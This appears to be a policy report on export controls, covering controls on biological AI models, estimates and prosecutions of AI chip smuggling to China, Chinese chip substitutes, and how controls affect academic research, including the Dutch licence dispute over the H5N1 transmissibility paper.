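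President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold for biological models because they are smaller. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule was a reporting requirement, not an export control, but it shows how officials might set a separate threshold for biology.

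Training computation is a weak guide to danger, however. A large model of plant genomes may be harmless, while a much smaller model trained on pathogens could be a greater concern. Officials could instead define a controlled model by its training data, which the developer can document. Developers can also choose what data to include. The Arc Institute, for example, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. But others can train an open model further on their own data, after which the original description would no longer be accurate.

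A definition based on what a model can do would track the risk most closely. It would also require tests that experts accept, and the results could change if someone connected the model to better software. Officials would be trying to control biological models whose function they cannot yet describe reliably. In the 1990s, they could not keep encryption software from spreading even though its function was clear.

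Publication is a further obstacle to controlling biological models, because many come from universities and non-profit institutes that release their weights. A control list entry limited to unpublished models would leave these out. Extending the entry to published models would restrict what scientists may publish and could face a First Amendment challenge.

The Australia Group's members discussed AI at their meetings in 2025 and 2026, noting its benefits and risks both times but announcing no control on models. On 26 October 2026 the US Treasury published a more concrete proposal, though it covers investment rather than exports. The draft rule would stop Americans from making certain deals with foreign companies that work on listed technologies in countries of concern. According to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*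 (2026), the list includes "certain computational or bioinformatics tools", DNA sequencing technology, laboratory automation, and some of the types of instrument covered by 3A069.

The proposal also covers the use of biological systems to produce vaccines, other medicines and biofuels. Officials can use broader definitions for investment than for exports, because a large investor can hire lawyers to study one deal, while an instrument company has to classify every product it ships. But a definition that includes vaccines would cover much of the ordinary drug industry. The Treasury is accepting comments until 7 December 2026.

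## Whether controls keep the technology from their targets

Controls on AI chips can slow China down only if most of the chips don't arrive, Chinese companies can't make enough of their own, and the shortage holds back Chinese AI. The evidence on smuggling is fairly good, because investigators can trace a server by its serial number. It is harder to judge how much the shortage holds back Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if American companies had sold chips freely.

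### How many chips smugglers deliver

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) derives the later figure from a simulation. The simulation sets a range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and adds up the chips. It covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries, and in the other, real cloud companies place large orders with server makers and send part of them on to China. The totals ran from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

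As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. In December 2024, the sellers together claimed to have around 100,000 H100s in stock. Sellers can exaggerate, and CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

A newer estimate is several times larger, partly because it covers more than one year. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200, a newer chip, counts as more than two.

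Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number for allegations that may be false or overstated, then increased it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

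The estimated total depends heavily on the detection rate. If investigators find 80% of smuggled chips, the true total is 1.25 times what they find, but if they find 10%, it is ten times as much. Epoch AI settled on a median detection rate of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

The agreement between the two methods is also less reassuring because Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS, and both organisations relied on many of the same newspaper investigations. Two cases, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the reported chips. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips in the Megaspeed case reached China.

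Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit, but this gap is very large and involves the product that smugglers want to move.

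By Epoch AI's figures, China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Another 660,000 smuggled in would have increased its stock by more than half, but would have been only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Many chips got past the controls, but the controls could still have kept a large amount of computing power out of China. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

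### Prosecutions

The largest American case concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and that brokers repacked them in unmarked boxes to ship to China. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

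A Commerce Department officer later inspected a warehouse where the servers were supposedly stored. Prosecutors say two brokers had filled it with thousands of dummy servers, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers between machines. One of the two, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. The founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has not pleaded guilty, and the third defendant is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports.

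Other cases are smaller:

- In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using a front company called Janford Realtor to send hundreds of Nvidia chips to China, according to Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.
- In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, as Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reported.
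- In October 2026 the FBI and other agencies announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, over $300 million worth of servers. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* adds that Taiwan had indicted nine people in a separate case the month before.

These cases are better evidence of how smugglers work than that prosecution stops them. The shipments in the Lui case allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, so whoever received the servers had used them for about two years before the arrest. Policy has also been inconsistent. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that the Justice Department announced one of its investigations, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

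Smuggling profits are large compared with the enforcement budget. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement. The agency's whole budget was $191 million in mid-2025, and the White House had asked for $313 million for fiscal year 2026. Under Secretary Kessler was still asking Congress for more staff in July 2026. More inspectors would help, but the warehouse of dummy servers suggests that inspection methods also matter.

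### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the clearest example of the large-order route in the CNAS model, if the suspicions about it are true. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that studies illicit trade through public records, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Bloomberg reported that these imports included at least 136,000 chips but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows American export law.

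American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. In the meantime, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary could still buy from companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026.

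Slow detection explains only part of the delay, and some of the leakage results from the government's other aims. BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025 and had held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). President Trump said his commerce secretary had been careful not to upset China.

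Critics also doubted that the listing would work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had omitted a footnote it often uses to cover foreign-made chips. BIS replied that its existing rules on advanced chips already cover foreign-made ones. This seems plausible given how far its foreign direct product rules reach.

A few days later, Bloomberg found firmer evidence that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had reached China. A Shanghai company had offered a rack containing 72 of the chips as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the loan papers gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built the rack. The data centre has links to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips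 turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, had claimed that these racks, which weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

Gigabyte then traced the serial number to a Malaysian customer, which had received the rack in late 2025 and had promised not to divert it. Gigabyte told reporters it didn't know how the rack got to Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so the buyer had no obvious reason to hide the rack from a Chinese bank in the loan papers.

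### Malaysia's plans

The American controls depend a good deal on officials in countries such as Malaysia. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but not to bring them in, and data centres there do not have to reveal their customers. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

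On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a plan to make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are and how many AI chips they import. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that he had no plans at the time to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and that he said he could not see which law would apply if it had bought chips for its own data centres. Officials later began checks on the company.

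The disclosure rules are still a plan. They would cover only chips under American controls, and the government expects to bring its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers. He told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

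Malaysia's permit rule is hard to enforce without that information, because customs officers can't notice that a chip has left if they never knew it had arrived. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the government admits it has no specific law against physical re-exports, which seems to conflict with the permit rule. Co-operation has also been poor in the other direction. Singapore complained that American officials gave it little help when it investigated Megaspeed in 2025.

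### Location checks on chips

Enforcement would be much easier if regulators could verify where a chip is. One method is to send it a signal over the internet and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. The chip also has to sign the reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it.

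A chip that is unplugged or cut off from the internet won't reply. Officials would then know which chips to ask about, but not where they are.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require some check of this kind on exported advanced chips, but would not require timed signals. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. The department could accept inspections instead.

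Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version allowed "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, and gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Allowing announced inspections is a weakness. The brokers in the Super Micro case could stage their warehouse because they knew an inspector was coming.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which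 can track where chips are. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though software is easier to run on a co-operative customer's machines than on those of a smuggler who wants to defeat it.

By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They also agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. None of the three was yet law. A separate bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Senate passed it in May and sent it to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

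### Chinese substitutes

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes the processor dies. SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and to remain three to four years behind in performance per chip until at least 2030.

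*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reached similar numbers with assumptions that favour Huawei. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. CFR uses this to argue for keeping the controls. But Nvidia supplies most of the world, and Huawei could supply a good part of China without matching Nvidia's total output.

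Within China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power, at least by data-sheet speeds, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the H20 restrictions. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Jensen Huang's warning about a protected market therefore has some support. Huawei gained customers when Nvidia left, although it couldn't make enough chips to replace what Nvidia would have sold.

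Some of Huawei's earlier Ascend chips were not really domestic, because they contained dies that intermediaries had ordered from TSMC. American officials believe Huawei obtained more than two million dies this way, enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips, which use two each. TSMC said it had alerted the US government to a possible violation, and BIS introduced the foundry presumption partly to prevent such orders. Estimates of what SMIC can make will be too high if they include these chips.

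Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's output now. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese companies have begun to make this memory, and Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports that the Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of it. The forecasts are sensitive to how much these companies can produce.

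Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips over a network with less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is catching up, but Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

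Supporters of the MATCH Act want to slow SMIC and the Chinese memory makers further by restricting older lithography machines and etching tools. They argue that Chinese companies buy equipment for older factories and then move it to more advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The existing controls still allow a large trade in chipmaking equipment, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

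### The gap in computing power and in models

Using customs and production records, Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power companies have installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, is in China.

The gap between the best models is much narrower than those shares suggest. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, measured from the first American model to reach a score to the first Chinese one to match it. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. Such an index can miss differences in reliability or in unusual tasks. It also compares only the best models. A country with a tenth of the computing power may have a model almost as good but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

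Chinese developers complain about chips. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation campaigning for tighter controls, cites DeepSeek's chief executive as saying chips are the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress, and Huawei's founder as admitting that Huawei's chips "lag the U.S. by a generation". It also says DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it.

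These remarks are useful because the speakers know their own position, but they also have motives to misstate it. A developer can blame the controls for a disappointing model, and Huawei may prefer Washington to think it is further behind than it is. Developers' purchases are perhaps better evidence. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was publicly known, and only two were trained on Chinese chips.

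### The missing comparison

None of this shows how much of the gap the controls caused, because no one can observe how China would have progressed without them.

Chinese companies had large stocks of chips before the controls began. High-Flyer, the investment firm that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek then trained V3 on H800s, which the original rules allowed. A good Chinese model in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how a company would manage with only the chips that the later rules allow.

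The rules also kept changing. China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. When the United States reversed the restrictions, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence. No version of the policy lasted long enough for researchers to observe a generation of models being developed under it.

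Developers can narrow the gap between models by using better algorithms or by training on a stronger model's answers, even while the gap in computing power grows.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies even without controls. A small share of the world's AI computing power therefore doesn't by itself show that controls worked. All countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18%, though many of them could buy Nvidia's chips freely.

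People who think the controls failed point to the small gap between American and Chinese models. If they are right, and computing power matters less than efficient software, the gap should stay about the same as American companies build ever larger data centres, and letting China buy H200 chips shouldn't narrow it much. Supporters answer that without the controls the gap would be smaller still, or China might lead. If supporters are right, the gap should widen as China's old stocks of chips wear out, and shrink some months after the United States loosens the rules. It should also be widest where computing power matters most, in the largest training runs and in serving millions of users.

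Prices are one test, since a shortage should make chips more expensive in China. Epoch AI found that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which fits the supporters' account. But CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Supply may have tightened since then, or many of the rented chips may have been older.

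A seven-month gap fits either account. The controls have probably reduced the amount of AI that China can run, because neither smugglers nor Huawei has come close to replacing what Nvidia could have sold. Their effect on the quality of China's best models is much less certain. A year or two of steady H200 sales would have helped test that effect, but Nvidia's withdrawal has ruled this out for now.

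### Biological equipment

Little comparable evidence exists on whether controls keep biological equipment from weapons programmes. Researchers can estimate chip smuggling because the trade is large, sellers advertise, and the servers have serial numbers that appear in financial records. A weapons programme might need only a few fermenters, which it could buy second-hand and would have strong reason to hide. Licence refusals are a poor measure of whether controls work because they don't show whether the buyer got the equipment elsewhere.

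The best-documented case dates from the late 1980s, before the Australia Group had agreed any biological controls. Iraq ordered large fermenters from a Swiss company, but the company failed to get an export licence. UN inspectors later established that Iraq had instead moved fermenters from a veterinary vaccine laboratory to its weapons plant. The refusal kept the Swiss equipment out of Iraq, but the country already had a substitute, acquired for civilian use.

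Export controls would have made little difference to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. The cult could buy equipment within Japan, so no export was needed. Its attack failed largely because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

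## Effects on research

Researchers who mean to publish their results can usually share them abroad without an export licence. The exemptions that allow this don't cover equipment or confidential information used in the work. The European exemptions are narrower than the American ones, as a Dutch virologist discovered in 2012. It is hard to say how much research the controls prevent, because governments tightened them at about the same time as they restricted visas and investigated scientists, and shortly before the pandemic.

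### The 1985 directive

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted. President Reagan largely accepted this in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. His administration agreed with the panel that universities were only a minor source of the technology reaching the Soviet Union, but thought the problem might grow.

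The policy was to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research, the funding agency was to classify it, and to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. Scientists would then know from the start whether they could publish.

The directive gives researchers less protection than universities sometimes suggest. It covers only federally funded work, and it allows other restrictions where a statute provides for them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that a careful reading of the directive and its covering memorandum revealed a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, since export controls are based on a statute. Researchers therefore depend mostly on the exclusions that BIS has written into the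 EAR.

### What American researchers may share

One exclusion from export controls in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) covers technology and software already published, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Some encryption software is an exception. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that an author, intending to publish it, sends to co-authors, journal editors or reviewers, including foreign ones.

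The second is the fundamental research exclusion. It covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The research can be quite practical, and it still qualifies if every journal rejects the resulting paper. BIS loosely estimates in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that "a large segment" of academic research is fundamental.

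BIS advises that the exclusion applies even to work with organisations on the Entity List, as long as the collaboration is limited to fundamental research. An engineer in Ohio can therefore write a paper with a colleague at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which BIS listed in 2020, and exchange drafts and results. But she can't post him an American-made sensor without a licence, however ordinary it is. Soon after the listing, the American company MathWorks cut off the institute's access to MATLAB, a standard program that engineers use for calculations and simulations.

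### How a project loses the exclusion

A laboratory usually loses the exclusion by signing a contract. If a drug company pays for a study and reviews the paper before publication only to check that it doesn't accidentally reveal the company's confidential information, the research still counts as fundamental. A short delay to protect a patent is also acceptable. But the University of California warns its researchers that the exclusion no longer applies if the company can withhold the results. Florida International University adds, in *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, that accepting limits on which nationalities may take part also brings a project under export controls.

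The exclusion can apply again if the restrictions expire or the sponsor removes them. Results can also lose the exclusion partway through a project if the university decides to keep them secret, which makes them subject to the EAR.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. Confidential technology that a manufacturer gives a laboratory to help with the work remains controlled, even if everyone involved intends to publish the findings, as does physical equipment. Universities that describe themselves as doing only fundamental research therefore still need someone to check their shipments and confidentiality agreements.

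If a laboratory loses the exclusion, the ordinary rules apply and somebody has to classify its technology. The laboratory may not need a licence, because most unpublished university technology isn't on the control list.

### A doctoral student and a controlled instrument

The deemed export rule worries universities because many of their researchers are foreign. The rule covers the release of controlled technology, which is different from letting someone use a controlled machine.

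Suppose a Chinese doctoral student in Boston uses a flow cytometer with 30 detectors, enough to fall under 3A069. She can run her samples, learn the controls from the operating manual and take the data home. The related entry for know-how covers developing and making such instruments, and using one doesn't teach her how to do either.

Her supervisor then wants to modify the optics, and the manufacturer sends its unpublished design drawings under a confidentiality agreement. Showing her the drawings could be a deemed export to China, for which BIS applies a presumption of denial. If she instead works out a better design herself and intends to publish it, the design arises from fundamental research and needs no licence, so she can discuss it with a former classmate in Shanghai before the paper comes out.

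For some equipment, including the fermenters in entry 2B352, the American list also covers know-how for using it. The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so a lesson only in operating the machine normally isn't covered. In 2005 BIS considered changing "and" to "or", which could have made many such lessons count as exports. Universities objected, and BIS dropped the idea the following year.

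The student's legal status matters too, since the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States. Since 2011, employers who sponsor a foreign worker for certain visas have had to certify whether the person will need a deemed export licence. Universities therefore have to check what a new foreign postdoctoral researcher will work on, even though a licence is almost never necessary.

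### The European exemptions

The EU regulation exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which means work undertaken mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. An engineer who designs a better sensor and publishes the design is doing fundamental research under US rules, but may not be doing basic research under EU rules, because a better sensor is a practical aim.

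The public-domain exemption is less help than the American one because it covers information that is already public. A new finding, by definition, isn't.

In 2021 the European Commission issued non-binding guidance to help research organisations set up internal compliance programmes like those of exporting companies. *The EU Research Security Initiative* (Héau, 2025) found that the guidance led a growing number of universities to start such programmes or speed them up. Institutions in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden seem to have been the most active, but awareness elsewhere is very uneven. Many universities lack the staff and money for the work, and the people who know the technology well enough to classify it are the scientists themselves.

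A licence decision, or even an answer to an enquiry, can take from several days to several months. A company with a long order book may be able to tolerate that delay, but a doctoral student on a four-month visit could leave before the answer arrives.

Since May 2024, European universities have also had to consider broader recommendations on "research security", which covers foreign interference and ethical abuses as well as unwanted transfers of knowledge. At least eight European countries have such national policies or are preparing them. If a university turns down a Chinese partner, the reason may be one of these policies rather than export law.

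### The H5N1 paper

The best-documented case of a government applying export controls to a scientific paper began at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Ron Fouchier's group, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, wanted to know whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could evolve to spread between people. They altered the virus genetically and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. Ferrets have airways similar to those of humans, so the new virus might have been able to spread between people too.

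Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and his group prepared a paper for the American journal *Science*. In December, an American advisory board on biosecurity unanimously recommended that the group leave out some details of the method. The board reviewed a revised version in March 2012 and recommended publication, although a third of its members still disagreed.

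Dutch officials then treated the manuscript as technology for producing a highly pathogenic H5 virus (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). These viruses are listed in Annex I, so sending the manuscript to *Science* would be an export requiring a licence. No European government had demanded a licence for a paper before. Fouchier told reporters, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Exporting without a licence carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. He then applied under protest, the government granted the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

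Dutch officials used export law partly because they had no other tool. Slides from a Dutch presentation, held by UNODA (2021), describe the licence as the only instrument the government thought was available. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a September letter to the lower house of parliament, ministers acknowledged that they had no policy for dual-use research at any stage, from the grant application to publication. An export licence is a poor substitute for such a policy because it comes after the experiment, when the virus already exists, and does not affect the risk of a laboratory accident.

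The medical centre went to court to challenge the requirement itself. Its lawyer argued that the methods were well known, and so in the public domain, and that the group had been doing basic research. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It reasoned that judges should read the exemptions narrowly because preventing the spread of weapons was a priority of the regulation. The court found that the group had gone beyond known methods by identifying the particular mutations, and it took the willingness of *Science* to publish the paper as a sign that the findings were new. It also decided that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that individual researchers could not determine for themselves whether their work was basic.

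By this reasoning almost no new paper could use the public-domain exemption, since a finding worth publishing is not yet public. The court's view of basic research is more defensible, although it puts biologists in an awkward position. Funders want to hear about vaccines and pandemic preparedness, and a scientist who promises them in a grant application will find it harder to claim later that the work had no practical aim. In an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in science policy, said Fouchier's statements had been inconsistent in this way.

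In mid-2015 the Amsterdam court of appeal annulled the judgment on procedural grounds. The medical centre had applied for and received a licence, so it had suffered no damage, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

The Haarlem ruling no longer stands, but the Dutch health minister told parliament in October 2015 that the judgment left the control system intact and that researchers had to check whether they needed a licence before publishing (*Vragen van het lid Ziengs*, 2015). Van der Bruggen believed that a scientist could still test the principle in court, either before applying for a licence or after being refused one. A scientist who published without doing either would risk prosecution.

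The United States would not have required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript if he had worked there. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had made a similar H5N1 virus, and the advisory board also reviewed the group's paper. But official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) had long stated that American scientists could send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence.

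The Dutch requirement delayed the paper by weeks, whereas the American review had taken months. Fouchier also stopped discussing the disputed details, according to van der Bruggen. Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research* reports that the Dutch foreign ministry received no licence applications for scientific papers in 2014 or 2015. This might mean that very little research needs a licence, that scientists avoided such work, or that they didn't ask. The US government also paused funding for some experiments of this type in October 2014, which affected Dutch laboratories that depended on American money.

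Enemark objects that the government had only two choices, to allow full publication or to stop it. He proposes a third, a licence to send the full findings to a list of named scientists who need them. This would be useful for something like a vaccine study. But he would also give the findings to diplomats from every member of the Biological Weapons Convention, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the restriction would probably achieve little.

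### Measuring the effect on science

Scientists in the United States and China have been writing fewer papers together. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023) compared the two countries with the EU, Britain and Japan across many fields and found that they were moving apart. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) counted articles and reviews from 2016 to 2021. American authors took part in about 40% of the world's internationally co-written papers until 2021, when their share fell to 35%. The proportion of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from about 25% to 23%.

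These studies describe a trend without isolating its cause. *Evolving landscape* attributes the divergence to geopolitics in general. The 2021 figures also come from a period when many laboratories had closed and few people could travel.

Other researchers have tried to measure the effects of particular policies, mostly investigations of scientists. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) cites two such studies, both on the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage. The programme began in November 2018 and led to charges against several academics over undisclosed links with China.

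- Aghion and colleagues (2023) used publication records to follow Chinese researchers who had American co-authors before the programme began. The average quality of their papers and of their co-authors fell, compared with Chinese researchers without such ties.
- Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Some 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research.

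Jia and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of the National Institutes of Health's investigations into American life scientists' foreign ties. After the investigations, scientists who had collaborators in China became less productive than those who had collaborators in other countries. The pandemic and most export rules affected both groups, which makes the comparison a good one but also means the study can't measure the effects of export controls.

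The Entity List may offer a better way to measure the effect of controls, since BIS listed some Chinese universities and left out others, but those it chose have links to the military and differ from the rest in many ways. Timing is also a problem. BIS's listing of the Harbin Institute of Technology took effect in June 2020, during the pandemic and within days of a presidential proclamation that barred many graduate students of universities with military links from entering the United States. A drop in the institute's joint papers after that date could be due to the listing, the pandemic or the proclamation.

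A researcher could partly separate the effect of the legal restrictions from the effects of visas, fear and excessive caution by comparing different kinds of work. The listing restricts equipment and software but leaves joint fundamental research lawful. If the legal restrictions cause the decline, experiments that need American instruments should fall most, including those without foreign co-authors. If joint papers in pure mathematics fall just as much, the other factors are more likely to be the cause.

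Institutions sometimes restrict research more than export controls require. After BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The IEEE has lawyers and could get a quick answer from the government. A professor who is unsure whether she may work with someone in Harbin can more easily find another co-author than get such an answer, and licensing statistics will not record that choice.

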